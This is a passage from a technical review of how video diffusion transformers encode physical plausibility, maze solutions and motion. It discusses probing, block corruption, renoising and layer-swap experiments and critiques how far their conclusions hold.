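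Results were much weaker on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras. Every model scored between about 55% and 68%, and the generators did about as well as the encoders. The generators also ranked differently. Esmati and colleagues had noticed that accuracy fell as the token vectors got longer, and suggested that a narrow network has to favour coarse structure over texture. On IntPhys 2, however, the widest of the three generators, LTX, came first. They call the trend suggestive, but three models whose ranking changes between benchmarks are very weak evidence for it.

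A probe can stay at chance even when its input contains the information it needs, so the chance-level probes on the clean latent don't establish Esmati and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer constructs the signal. In a toy case, $a$ records whether an object is present (1) or absent (0) before a screen comes down, and $b$ records the same after the screen lifts. The possible clips $(a, b)$ are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the impossible ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each value of $a$ and each value of $b$ is equally common among possible and impossible clips, so a logistic regression on $a$ and $b$ gives both a weight of zero and stays at chance, although $|a-b|$ separates the clips perfectly.

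*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) applied a similar method to clean latents. It took features on a 4 × 4 grid and computed their absolute change from frame to frame. A linear readout of those changes picked the impossible clip in 77.9% of pairs. With the grid features added, it classified 62.1% of single videos correctly. So the latent contains information about plausibility, as it must, because the transformer receives the video only through the latent. The transformer puts this information into a form that a linear probe can read, and the gap between 62% and Wan's 81% suggests that it does so far better than a fixed formula.

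### Does V-JEPA know less physics?

*Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) ranks V-JEPA first and the generator last, the reverse of the order above. The paper tests the 13-billion-parameter LTX on IntPhys 2 and on MVP, a benchmark of nearly identical pairs of clips with opposite answers. On IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. On MVP, the model has to answer correctly for both clips in a pair.

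| Benchmark | Probe | Best V-JEPA model | LTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | Linear, on averaged tokens | 50.98% | 49.02% |
| IntPhys 2 | Attention over separate tokens | 66.67% | 47.06% |
| MVP | Linear, on averaged tokens | 48.74% | 49.95% |
| MVP | Attention over separate tokens | 94.03% | 84.33% |

With a linear probe, the kind that Esmati and colleagues use, LTX and V-JEPA are about equal. Their scores on IntPhys 2 differ by one scene out of 51. V-JEPA does better with a more flexible probe. On MVP, a small neural network reading averaged tokens scored 87.26% with V-JEPA and 69.16% with LTX. The two papers therefore conflict much less than their rankings do, because a linear probe misses much of what V-JEPA encodes.

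V-JEPA can also distinguish plausible from implausible videos without a probe. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) measured the model's surprise, which is the error in its predictions as a video unfolds. Choosing the more surprising clip of each IntPhys pair as the implausible one gave error rates of at most 0.28% on each of the three kinds of violation. The 81% and 71% above therefore compare how easily a linear probe can read plausibility from averaged activations, and are a poor guide to which model encodes more physics.

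Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of each test video and applied the same probe again, a control that would also make the generators' IntPhys and InfLevel scores easier to interpret. LTX's linear score on IntPhys 2 fell from 49.02% to 19.61%, close to guessing, so its probe depended on the order of events. The linear score of one V-JEPA model didn't change, which means its probe relied on some cue unrelated to how the objects moved.

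### Coarse steps and fresh noise

Wan's probe was much less accurate after a 20-step inversion (0.57) than after a 100-step one (0.82). Using 40 steps restored most of the accuracy. Heun's method, which averages the velocities at the two ends of each step, recovered part of it with 20 steps. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical signal depends on the exact path from noise to clip, and that a coarse path loses it even though it ends in nearly the same place.

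They raise this as an objection to *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026). Tang, Zhong and Ding skip the inversion and add random noise directly to a clean latent, then run CogVideoX-2B once and read the activations. Only one path leads to a given clip, so fresh noise puts the latent on a different path, which ends in a different clip. At high noise levels, the activations may partly describe that other clip.

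The exact path probably doesn't matter this much. Training inputs are made by mixing a clean latent with fresh noise, so latents noised this way resemble what the network was trained on. A 20-step inversion may produce a latent whose noise still contains traces of the video, unlike anything in training, which could make the probe fail. Kneifl and colleagues also added fresh noise, and they read gravity from the activations with high accuracy. A simple test would be to mix fresh noise into the IntPhys latents at $t=0.5$ and fit the same probes. If they reach about 0.82, the inversion isn't needed for probing.

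Tang, Zhong and Ding found a weaker signal, but their material was harder. They used about 4,500 clips that seven text-to-video generators had produced and people had rated for physical common sense. They measured the signal by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen plausible clip scores higher than a randomly chosen implausible one, where 0.5 is chance. The best linear probe, at block 10 and the highest of three noise levels, reached 0.638, compared with 0.537 for the noised latent alone.

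Some of the probes' performance might come from recognising which generator made a clip, since the activations cluster strongly by generator. Probes trained and tested on a single generator's clips still scored 0.534 to 0.712. Probes trained on one generator's clips and tested on another's averaged only 0.538, so most of what they had learned was specific to one generator's mistakes. General picture quality seems to matter less. A rough quality score alone gave 0.555, and removing the part of the activations that varied with it barely changed the result.

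The two studies' results also differ on depth within the same model, CogVideoX-2B. Plausibility was most readable at block 21 in one study and at block 10 in the other, which sampled every fifth block. The most readable block evidently depends on the videos and how the experimenter averages the activations, as well as on the network.

### Corrupting one block at a time

Esmati and colleagues start from the recovered noise of 180 plausible scenes and use Wan to regenerate each clip as a baseline. They then regenerate each clip 30 more times, once per block, adding noise to that block's output at every denoising step. The noise has half the standard deviation of the token it corrupts. This produces 5,400 perturbed clips.

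To score a clip, they run it backward through the intact network and apply the plausibility probe. V-JEPA's kind of surprise isn't available, because a diffusion model doesn't predict what comes next, so the probe's output takes its place. Write $z^-_s$ for the raw score that the probe at inversion step $s$ gives to "implausible", and $z^+_s$ for its score for "plausible". The surprise of a video $V$ is the gap between them:

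$$\psi_s(V) = z^-_s(V) - z^+_s(V)$$

With $\bar\psi$ as the average over the chosen steps, the surprise shift for block $b$ is

$$\Delta_b = \bar\psi(V_b) - \bar\psi(V_{\text{base}})$$

The main runs use only the halfway step. Surprise is the probe's implausible score minus its plausible score. If the baseline clip scores −1.5 for implausible and 2.0 for plausible, its surprise is −3.5. If the corrupted clip scores 0.5 and 0.2, its surprise is 0.3, a shift of +3.8. A positive shift means that the probe rates the corrupted clip as less plausible than the baseline.

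| Model | Blocks | Most readable block | Where noise raised surprise most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-1.3B | 30 | 22 | Blocks 0 to 8, with a peak around 3 to 5 and smaller effects throughout |
| CogVideoX-2B | 30 | 21 | The first few blocks, with a partial recovery late in the network |
| LTX-2B | 28 | 17 | Early and late blocks, with less effect in the middle |

Esmati and colleagues interpret this to mean that the early blocks establish the physical structure, that later blocks pass it on and transform it, and that the structure becomes linearly readable only at intermediate depth.

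### Why the most readable block may matter less

That reading is at least coherent, and the screen example shows how it could work. Suppose an early block writes $a$ and $b$ to the residual stream, a middle block computes $|a-b|$ as a by-product, and the remaining blocks use $b$ to determine whether the object appears. A linear probe would then perform at chance after the early block and perfectly after the middle one. But changing $b$ would make the object appear or disappear, while changing $|a-b|$ would have no effect because no later block uses it.

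The noise in this experiment is less selective because it is added to the whole residual stream as it leaves a block. At block 22, the stream still contains what earlier blocks wrote, so noise there corrupts $a$, $b$ and $|a-b|$ together. Likewise, a large effect at block 4 shows only that later blocks depend on the stream at that point, not that block 4 computes anything about physics. Adding the noise to the block's own contribution, before it joins the stream, would come closer to testing the block itself.

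Another, more targeted test of the two possibilities would be to remove only the probe's direction from the stream at block 22 and compare the resulting clip with one made after removing a random direction of similar variance. If the objects behave the same way in both clips, the model doesn't use the signal that the probe reads there, at least not in that direction.

### Early damage spreads

Noise added at block 4 of Wan passes through 25 more blocks, while noise added at block 22 passes through only 7. Early blocks could therefore rank highest even in a measurement unrelated to physics.

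*HARU* (2026), a method for protecting photographs from unwanted animation, measures this directly. It removes the contribution of a word such as "waving" from the video tokens at one block. At an early denoising step, removing it in a shallow block changed the predicted velocity about seven times as much as removing it in a middle block, mostly because the blocks in between amplified the change. A peak in the early blocks is therefore expected by default.

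Work on compressing these models has produced similar results. *Boundary-Protection W8A8 HiFloat8 Quantization for Large-Scale Text-to-Video Diffusion Transformers* (2026) stored the numbers in a 40-block version of Wan at lower precision and found that the first two and last three blocks were the most sensitive. LTX is also sensitive at both ends in the table, although rounding errors don't test physics specifically. In image generators, *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that deleting an early block can make generation fail completely.

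General fragility doesn't explain every detail. If it did, one might expect Wan's effect to peak at blocks 0 and 1 instead of 3 to 5, although the rounding study used a larger model and a different kind of error. Which blocks matter most also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Cole and Grierson bent the cross-attention maps of the same small Wan model, the middle blocks had the most influence. The differences between the three generators needn't reflect different ways of handling physics, since *Sparsity Should Be ALLOTted by Output* (2026) found that the layer most sensitive to sparse attention also varies from model to model.

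A fairer comparison would tune the noise strength for each block so that all blocks change the predicted velocity by the same amount on the same latent. If blocks 3 to 5 still raised surprise the most, the size of the immediate change could not explain it, so the cause would have to be how the velocity changed. Generating one more video per block at a second noise strength would also help, because the published profile uses only one strength.

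### Can the probe judge a damaged clip?

The surprise shift is easy to misread because every perturbed clip began as a plausible one. Suppose the baseline above has a surprise of −3.5, and corruption leaves a grey smear that the probe scores equally for both classes. The surprise is now 0, so the shift is +3.5. This looks like a large loss of physical plausibility, but the probe's equal scores don't indicate whether the smear is plausible.

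Repeating the experiment on impossible scenes would reveal this. If damage only makes the probe unsure, clips that started with a surprise of +3.5 should fall toward 0. If damage makes clips look impossible whatever they show, their surprise should stay high or rise. Reporting how many clips cross from plausible to implausible would also help, because the average surprise can shift a lot without any clip crossing.

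In IntPhys, a vanishing object violates physics. In a corrupted network, an object may vanish because the network can no longer draw it. The probe would correctly classify the clip as impossible, but that wouldn't show that the corrupted block normally preserves objects while they are hidden. Before comparing blocks, one would want to exclude clips in which the object disappears or breaks up in full view.

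Another easy test is to blur the 180 baseline clips or add grain, which damages them without involving the network, and score them again with the probe. If a moderate blur raises surprise as much as noise in block 4 does, the probe is responding to poor image quality. The LPIPS-matched comparison between blocks described earlier is a stricter version of this test.

None of this removes the dependence on one classifier. Human raters who don't know which block was corrupted would be the best replacement. *LikePhys* offers an automatic method that needs no trained probe. It scores a video by how well a diffusion model can denoise it, because impossible events should be harder to denoise. But in tests by Tang, Zhong and Ding, its AUC was 0.554 and 0.488 on clips from two CogVideoX models and 0.627 on clips from Wan, so it would be a weak measure of plausibility in generated video.

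### Using the signal, with an outside judge

Tang, Zhong and Ding then used plausibility readings to change clips and scored the results with a separate benchmark, PhyGenBench, which uses other AI models as judges. They trained a small network, the verifier, to predict plausibility from the activations at block 10. In one method, the generator starts four clips from different noise, drops the two that score worst partway through, and later drops one more.

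On CogVideoX-2B this scored 0.515, compared with 0.370 for the ordinary model. Dropping clips at random scored 0.490, and the paper attributes much of the gain to sampling several clips. Sampling can't be the reason, because a clip chosen at random from four is on average no better than a single clip. The 0.370 comes from the benchmark's own publication, so differences in the set-up probably explain the gap between 0.370 and 0.490. If so, the verifier adds 0.025 to the score.

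The other method pushes the latent. At moderate noise levels, the team computes which small change to the latent would most increase the verifier's score $r$, and subtracts a multiple of it from the predicted noise, so that removing the noise moves the latent that way:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon - w\,\sigma\,\nabla_x \log r(x)$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise prediction after ordinary guidance, $\sigma$ the noise scale and $w$ the strength of the push. The gradient passes through only the first ten blocks. On CogVideoX-5B, selection alone left the benchmark score almost unchanged (0.365 against 0.363), and adding the push raised it to 0.496. This gain is better evidence than a surprise shift, because the verifier that supplied the push wasn't used to score the outcome. It still doesn't show that the generator uses the signal at block 10, since the push acts on the latent and could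 improve a clip in some other way. Comparing it with an equally large push from a verifier trained on shuffled labels would show how much of the gain depends on plausibility.

The gain didn't carry over to the 14-billion-parameter Wan model. Adding the push lowered the score from 0.612 with selection alone to 0.606, and the AI judge called 157 of 160 comparisons with the ordinary model ties. Wan and CogVideoX-5B responded very differently to the push, even though plausibility was about equally readable in both. The verifier's AUC on held-out clips was 0.657 for Wan and 0.660 for CogVideoX-5B, although Wan's verifier had learned from only 591 clips, about a third as many as CogVideoX-5B's.

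## Finding when and where a solution is fixed

Several teams have used mazes and puzzles to find out at which denoising step and in which layers the answer forms. These tasks are easier to score than physical plausibility because software can work out the right answer and compare it with the clip. Judging whether a clip looks physically plausible takes a trained probe or a panel of raters.

Saying when and where a solution is fixed can involve three separate claims. An answer is *visible* at a step if an observer can read it from the model's forecast of the finished clip. It is *fixed* at a step if disturbing the run after that step no longer changes it. A layer *computes* the answer if it turns information that doesn't yet determine the answer into information that does. Only a disturbance can show that an answer is fixed. With a solver that adds no randomness, the starting noise, the prompt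 and any input image determine the whole clip before the first step, even if early forecasts seem to contain several answers.

### Reading a maze route from the forecast

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) used mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping into a frozen lake. The model receives a picture of the maze as its first frame, so almost everything except the elf's route is given. They tested the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, which takes 40 denoising steps, and a fast version of HunyuanVideo-1.5, which takes 8.

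At each step they took the forecast $\hat{x}_1$, the finished latent implied by the current velocity, and ran it through the video decoder, which gives a blurry clip. For every cell of the maze, they counted the pixels that differed from the background, summed over all frames. This gives a vector $m_k$ for step $k$, which they compared with the vector $m_T$ for the finished clip:

$$C_k = \frac{m_k \cdot m_T}{\lVert m_k\rVert\,\lVert m_T\rVert}$$

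The team left out the goal cell, so a 2 × 2 maze would have three counts. If the finished clip has counts of (10, 8, 0) and the forecast has (5, 3, 1), the similarity is 0.98. A forecast of (5, 0, 4), in which the elf takes the other route, still scores 0.61 because both routes share the starting cell.

Over 163 mazes of 4 × 4 cells, Wan's forecasts reached an average similarity of 0.93 at step 5 and nearly 1 at step 10. Finished clips from different seeds scored only about 0.32, so the shared starting corner doesn't explain the result. The measure ignores order, so an elf that visited the same cells in reverse would score 1. In HunyuanVideo the similarity levelled off within the first 10–15% of the schedule, or roughly one of its eight steps. Newman and colleagues call this early plan commitment.

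It may seem odd that a route is readable when noise makes up 97% of the latent, as it does in this set-up after step 5. But the route is spread over many numbers. Suppose that two possible clips differ by $\delta$ in each of $n$ numbers, and that the noise has weight $\sigma$. Along the line between the two clips, the gap in standard deviations of the noise is

$$\frac{(1-\sigma)\,\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

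If two routes differ by 1 in 2% of the latent's 2.1 million numbers, the gap between them is about 1 after the first step, when noise could easily hide it, and about 6 after the fifth, when noise could hardly hide it. This rough calculation agrees with the team's finding that step 2 is too early for useful forecasts. Larger mazes have smaller cells, so two routes differ in fewer numbers, which may be why routes in larger mazes tend to settle later.

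### Choosing seeds by their early forecasts

If most routes are readable by step 5, finishing every clip wastes computation. Newman and colleagues therefore run many seeds for a few steps, score the forecasts, and finish only the best. With a budget of $B$ passes, $T$ steps per clip, $\tau$ steps before scoring and $K$ finished clips, they can try

$$N = \left\lfloor\frac{B-KT}{\tau}\right\rfloor + K$$

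seeds. For $B = 400$, $T = 40$, $\tau = 5$ and $K = 1$, that makes 73 seeds instead of 10.

The score is one minus the ratio of the elf's final distance from the gift to its starting distance, minus half the fraction of frames it spends in a lake. An elf that starts six cells from the gift, ends one cell away and spends 20% of the frames in lakes scores $1 - 1/6 - 0.1 = 0.73$.

With 400 passes and two finished clips, at least one clip solved 98.7% of the 4 × 4 mazes, compared with 86.8% when the team finished every seed and kept the best two. On 10 × 10 mazes, the rates were 19.7% and 9.9%. The early score also predicted which seeds would succeed, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.95 depending on maze size. This is better evidence than the similarity curve that the answer is visible early, because it tests the forecast against the final outcome. However, part of the higher success rate comes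 from the scoring program, which knows where the lakes are. Decoding the forecasts also takes time. At equal accuracy, the method was 3.2 times faster on the smallest mazes but only 1.1 times faster on the largest.

Few single clips solved mazes that needed more than about 12 moves, so the team chained clips together, using the last frame of a promising clip as the first frame of the next. On mazes needing 10 to 13 moves, chaining raised the success rate to 67.3%, from 16.4% with seed selection alone and 7.3% with neither method, but it used up to three times as many passes.

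A route that settles early can still be a bad one. In some test mazes, the gift was near the elf but behind a lake tile, so the legal route was a detour of four or five moves. Only 6% of clips for these mazes showed a correct solution, and in the most common failure the elf walked straight through the lake.

### Several candidates in one forecast

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, decode forecasts in the same way but emphasise how unsettled the early ones are. Their main model is Wan 2.2 fine-tuned on VBVR, a large set of synthetic visual puzzles. In one early forecast, a robot takes both the upper and the lower route through a maze, and in another, a plant moves toward four different shelves. When the task is to rotate an object, the forecast can show several orientations overlaid. As denoising continues, all but one of the candidates fade. Li and colleagues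 saw a similar change in attention maps, where competing positions for a ball narrowed to one.

The team inspected 200 examples by hand and found such candidates in 72% of them. They propose that the model explores several solutions in parallel and discards the bad ones, a process they call Chain-of-Steps. They contrast this with an earlier hypothesis, Chain-of-Frames, in which a video model works through a problem frame by frame.

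The forecasts alone don't establish that, because the best forecast is an average of the clips still compatible with the noisy latent. If the latent leaves a 60% chance of the upper route and a 40% chance of the lower, the best forecast is

$$\hat{x}_1 = 0.6\,x_{\text{upper}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{lower}}$$

which would show one robot clearly and another faintly. As the latent becomes less noisy, one of them disappears without the network having compared their merits. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates are too coherent and too relevant to the task to be ordinary blur, and that the fine-tuned model produces more of them than general video models do. But an average of a few coherent clips would also contain coherent objects, and training on puzzles should make the model's remaining possibilities look more like puzzle answers.

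In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, found the same patterns in a Wan 2.2 model trained on a larger set of puzzles. They also found them in a model that alternates between text and images, so the effect isn't specific to video. They give examples but don't report how often the patterns occur.

### Wrong answers rarely turn into right ones

Wang and colleagues also report self-correction. In one example, the first forecast shows the wrong number of cubes in the wrong arrangement, and later forecasts correct both. *VGI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles in realistic scenes, measured how often this happens by decoding forecasts from four open-weight models at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40 and labelling how the answer changed between them.

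Between steps 4 and 10, 23.1% of the clips changed from one wrong answer to another, and between steps 10 and 20, 24.8% did. From step 20 to step 40, 90.6% of answers stayed the same. No more than 0.9% of the clips changed from wrong to right in any interval. All the published percentages fit a sample of 117 clips, in which case 0.9% is a single clip.

These answers become fixed later than the small-maze routes did, so solutions are not always fixed by step 5. The low rate of correction may be partly because the puzzles are hard. Ordinary Wan 2.2 scores 21.5 out of 100 on the benchmark, and a model that changed its answer at random would usually pick another wrong one.

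Training may change this. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller Wan 2.2 model for correct answers. Before this training, the model's forecast in a colour-sequence puzzle settled on blue within the first few of 30 steps. After training, its forecast began as purple, changed at step 6 and ended as pink, the correct answer. This is only one example, but it shows that a wrong early forecast isn't always final.

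### Disturbing the latent

To test whether a route is fixed, Newman and colleagues stopped a run at a chosen step, added noise to the forecast to return it to that step's noise level, and let the run continue. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25%, while routes from different seeds differed by 68%. The paper's text defines this difference as one minus the cosine similarity, but a figure caption refers to the overlap of visited cells. Renoising earlier or in a larger maze changed the route more.

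The routes stayed similar even when the team renoised after the first step, and the team concludes from this that the initial noise largely encodes the route. But if the added noise is fresh, almost nothing of the initial noise remains, so the route must come from the forecast mixed with the fresh noise. One pass through the network would then be enough to turn the initial noise into a rough route.

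Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *VideoJAM* on ordinary scenes, using existing videos instead of the model's own forecasts. They noised each video to step 20, 60 or 80 of a 100-step schedule and let the model denoise it from there. Starting from step 20 changed the entire video. Starting from step 60 kept the coarse motion and structure but could change the appearance, and starting from step 80 kept the appearance too. They conclude that steps 20 to 60 determine the coarse motion.

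The evidence is a set of example clips from only three starting points, so the motion could become fixed anywhere in that range. This finding doesn't contradict the maze result. The two schedules remove noise at different rates, so step 20 of 100 and step 8 of 40 may not be equally noisy. A maze picture also determines almost everything except the route, whereas in ordinary scenes the model has to recover the whole layout and motion from the noised video.

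A second experiment suggests why motion often goes wrong in these steps. The team added noise to 35,000 training videos to match random steps, and compared the model's training error when the frames were in the correct order and when they were shuffled. Until about step 60, shuffling made almost no difference, so the training error hardly penalises incoherent motion at the steps where coarse motion takes shape.

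Wang and colleagues used a harsher disturbance. They either replaced the entire latent with Gaussian noise at a single step or replaced a single frame with noise at every step. Replacing the whole latent lowered the model's score on VBVR's test puzzles from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame did much less damage. They take this as evidence that reasoning happens across the denoising steps rather than across the frames.

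That conclusion doesn't follow. In any video diffusion model, erasing the latent between steps destroys nearly everything the model has computed. But erasing one frame leaves the others, which the model can use to fill the gap. A better test of the frame-by-frame hypothesis would be to check whether noise in the early frames damages the later ones more than noise in the later frames damages the early ones.

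In the same experiment, the model was most sensitive to noise around steps 20 to 30. The rise up to that point is expected, because injecting noise at the very start only changes the seed. The drop afterwards is more surprising, because erasing the latent late leaves few steps to regenerate the clip. The team suggests that the solution is nearly final by steps 20 to 30 and that later steps matter less for reasoning.

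Two of the team's other results also make it hard to conclude that steps matter more than frames. A version that takes 4 steps instead of 50 still scored 0.605, although the team had halved the strength of the puzzle training to combine it with the speed-up. Reducing the output to one frame lowered the score slightly more, to 0.581.

Changing the latent gives weak evidence about any particular component, because every block in every remaining step receives the changed latent. Whether the route survives shows whether information about it was in what the experimenter kept or in what they removed, but not which block put the information there or which one uses it. Changing the activations at one block leaves the earlier blocks in that pass untouched, and repeating the change at other depths, with everything else equal, shows where the change matters.

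### Swapping layers

Wang and colleagues made such a change in the 40 layers of their Wan 2.2 model, though on a much simpler task than a maze. The model had to pick out an object on a blank background. They ran the first denoising step on two versions of the scene, for example one with a cat and one with a bicycle, and recorded the representation at every layer. They then repeated one run, replacing the representation at a single layer with the one from the other run, and checked whether the model picked out the other scene's object.

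They did this for ten pairs of objects and five seeds. Swapping an early layer seldom changed the object. For every pair and seed, the flip rate rose sharply in the middle of the network and fell toward the end. Swapping a single layer between about 15 and 35 could reverse the result, and in the illustrated case it was layer 21.

Either the early layers therefore don't yet contain enough to determine the object, or later layers overwrite what they contain. The prompt could cause the overwriting, since it enters every block through cross-attention. The swapped representation in the middle layers is enough to determine the object, so these layers are the best candidates for where the model selects it. The model may also select the object earlier, with the middle layers only carrying the result forward.

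The fall in the late layers is harder to interpret. Swapping the complete residual stream just before the output would reproduce the other run's prediction, so the flip rate should approach 100%. The paper's formula doesn't specify exactly what the swap replaces, but since the rate falls, it is probably something smaller, such as what one block adds to the stream. In that case, a late layer may have little effect because earlier layers have already added the choice to the stream.

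Esmati and colleagues report that noise affected physical plausibility most in the first nine blocks of the small Wan model. The swap results don't contradict this, since the experiments used different models and tasks. A swap between two nearly identical scenes is also far more selective than noise, which makes it much better suited to locating a choice.

Wang and colleagues then tried to connect the middle layers to actual puzzles. At the first denoising step, they averaged the representations in layers 20 to 29 across three seeds, hoping to keep what the three runs had in common.

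| Change at the first step | Score on VBVR's test puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 0.685 |
| Average three seeds in layers 0–9 | 0.688 |
| Average three seeds in layers 0–39 | 0.690 |
| Average three seeds in layers 20–29 | 0.716 |
| Average four seeds in layers 20–29 | 0.729 |
| Average six seeds in layers 20–29 | 0.675 |

The pattern is consistent with a special role for the middle layers, but the differences are small. Averaging six seeds instead of five lowered the score by 0.045, which is more than the gain from averaging three. The comparison also leaves out layers 10–19 and 30–39, so it can't show whether layers 20–29 are better than their neighbours. The method did raise the scores of two other fine-tuned models on most benchmarks, but a better score doesn't show that these layers compute the answer, because averaging could help by removing irregularities unrelated to solving puzzles.

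*CausalAlign* (2026), a study of camera motion in generated video, shows how to separate the three claims. It tracks how well the camera's motion can be read from inside the network, how much an intervention on the motion signal changes the camera's path, and how far the latent has settled on a geometry. The latent settles early and stays settled, while readability and the effect of the intervention both decline in the late steps. An experimenter who tested only a late step might conclude that the network has no usable motion signal, even though the signal had affected the path before it settled.

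The intervention on motion also had a much larger effect than an equally large change to other content. The same control would make the layer swaps more convincing. For mazes, the swap could use two pictures that differ only by a lake tile that changes the shortest route. If patching one middle layer made the elf take the other maze's route, while an equally large patch from a maze with a differently coloured elf did not, there would be much stronger evidence that the middle layers help determine the route.

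## Pushing activations along a direction that encodes motion

Patching one run's activations into another changes everything that differs between the two runs. To test a single property, such as which way a ball rolls, an experimenter can instead find a direction in activation space that corresponds to that property and push the activations along it. Kneifl and colleagues did this in three video generators, after checking how well the activations encode motion.

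### An earlier motion feature

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt with AnimateDiff in *Video Diffusion Models are Training-free Motion Interpreter and Controller*. They reasoned that most of an activation describes what is in the picture, which hides the part that depends on motion, so they subtracted the average over all frames at each position. Suppose one channel (a single number in the activation vector) has the values 5, 6, 7 and 8 over four frames of one clip, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in another. After the subtraction, both clips have −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the shared trend remains and the difference in content is gone.

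The team made clips in which the whole scene slid in a known direction, and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of channels that vary most. The top two combinations separated the directions only after the subtraction. Only a few channels contributed much to them. One of these channels fell as the view panned right and rose as it panned left, so it seems to track how far the scene has moved rather than its velocity.

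Xiao and colleagues call these channels, with the average removed, the motion feature, or MOFT. To control a clip, they compared its MOFT in a chosen region with a target and adjusted the noisy latent by gradient descent to reduce the difference. Motion fidelity was 31.1 when they matched raw activations, 67.1 when they subtracted the average, and 82.5 when they also kept only the motion channels. Picture quality hardly changed (0.693, against 0.697 without guidance). The fidelity score compares only the directions of movement, not the distances, and they acknowledge that the method can't set the amount of motion precisely.

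This intervention acts on the latent, as does the later work on motion heads. It shows that a latent with the right MOFT tends to produce the right movement, but it does not show that the network's later layers use the MOFT channels.

### Reading motion from simulated clips

Kneifl and colleagues used the image-to-video versions of Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). These models receive a clean first frame along with the noisy latent. The team left the prompt empty so that the text couldn't reveal the motion. All balls in the simulator have the same density, so a ball's mass follows from its visible size. Otherwise, a probe couldn't be used to recover momentum from the video.

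As a baseline, the team fitted matching probes to the input, which is the noised latent joined to the first frame. The table gives $R^2$ averaged over ten blocks, with signal and noise at equal strength. The gain over the input baseline is in brackets.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
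| Rolling direction, x component | 0.99 (+0.07) | 0.99 (+0.25) | 0.87 (−0.01) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (+0.24) | 0.76 (+0.54) | 0.58 (−0.01) |
| Angle between two balls' paths before they collide | 0.54 (+0.59) | 0.33 (+0.31) | 0.03 (−0.02) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |

The transformer accounts for most of the gravity score in Wan and CogVideoX and about half of it in Open-Sora. The input alone predicts speed and direction well at this noise level, and in Open-Sora the activations predict direction no better than the input does.

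At the highest noise level, −40 dB, probes on the input performed at chance for every quantity, but the rolling ball's motion could already be read from the activations. Wan and CogVideoX reached their best scores when the input was still very noisy, while Open-Sora did so only around the middle of denoising. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the information, though "collects" may be more accurate, since a trace of the clip is still spread thinly over the latent at −40 dB.

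Information about the ball's path may also leak into these probes through the choice of tokens. The probes average only the tokens in a disk around the ball, and the experimenters place the disk using the simulator's record of the ball's path. When the ball rolls right, the disk moves right with it. If activations differ at all between the left and right of the picture, the average could reveal the ball's path even if the network had not detected a ball. The input probes use the same disk but would hardly benefit, because noise looks much the same everywhere.

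An average over all tokens can't leak the path in this way. In Wan, it still gave 0.78 for speed and 0.85 for direction at 0 dB, so the information is present at that noise level. The claim about −40 dB is less certain.

### Storage at the ball's own tokens

To locate the information, the team compared the disk around the ball with other sets of tokens at 0 dB. The disk has 1.5 times the ball's radius and covers only 1–2% of the tokens, but it gave better readings than the average of all the tokens. It also outperformed the single token at the ball's centre by 0.04 to 0.09.

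The gap between the disk and the overall average is weak evidence for local storage, because averaging over all tokens dilutes a local signal. If 1.5% of the tokens carried the signal, the overall average would contain it at 1.5% of its strength, mixed with variation from the rest of the picture. Comparing the disk with two decoys of the same size is more informative. One decoy followed the mirror image of the ball's path, and the other stayed at the mirror image of the ball's starting point. The moving decoy still contained some information about direction, which suggests that the leak is real, but the disk on the ball contained much more. The stationary decoy contained even less than the moving one, especially in CogVideoX.

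Not every quantity is concentrated in this way. In Wan, a ball's radius is about as readable from the overall average (0.98) as from the disk (0.99). The total momentum of two balls is more readable from the overall average (0.82) than from their disks (0.74).

The collisions show where in time the models encode speed, because each ball's speeds before and after contact are almost uncorrelated. Tokens from after the collision gave the best reading of the later speed, but tokens from before it reached 80% of that score in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. Tokens from after the collision reached 67%, 51% and 10% of the score for the earlier speed in the same three models.

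The first effect, which Kneifl and colleagues call anticipation, shows that information about the later frames reaches the earlier tokens. The models don't need to predict the collision's outcome for this to happen, because the noised input contains the whole clip and attention runs both backward and forward in time.

### Transfer to new scenes

To check whether the probes had learned something specific to a wooden floor seen from above, the team tested them in scenes with a checkerboard floor, a rolling can instead of a ball, five colliding balls instead of two, or a camera placed to the side. The unchanged probes had a negative $R^2$ in 26 of 57 tests, but their readings still had a median correlation of 0.896 with the true values.

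A probe's readings can correlate well with the true speeds and still have a negative $R^2$, because a constant error lowers $R^2$ but not the correlation. If the true speeds are 1, 2 and 3 and a probe reads 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, but the squared errors add up to 12 and the squared deviations from the mean to only 2, so $R^2$ is 1 − 12/2 = −5. The team therefore used ten clips from each new scene to fit a gain and an offset, without changing the probe's direction. The median $R^2$ was then 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.981 and 0.977 in the original scenes. Open-Sora reached only 0.295, compared with 0.842 in the original scenes.

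Probes on the overall average mostly failed to transfer, even with the correction. Their median score was 0.032 on the new floor and 0.773 with the can, which was the only change that did not alter the background or the number of objects.

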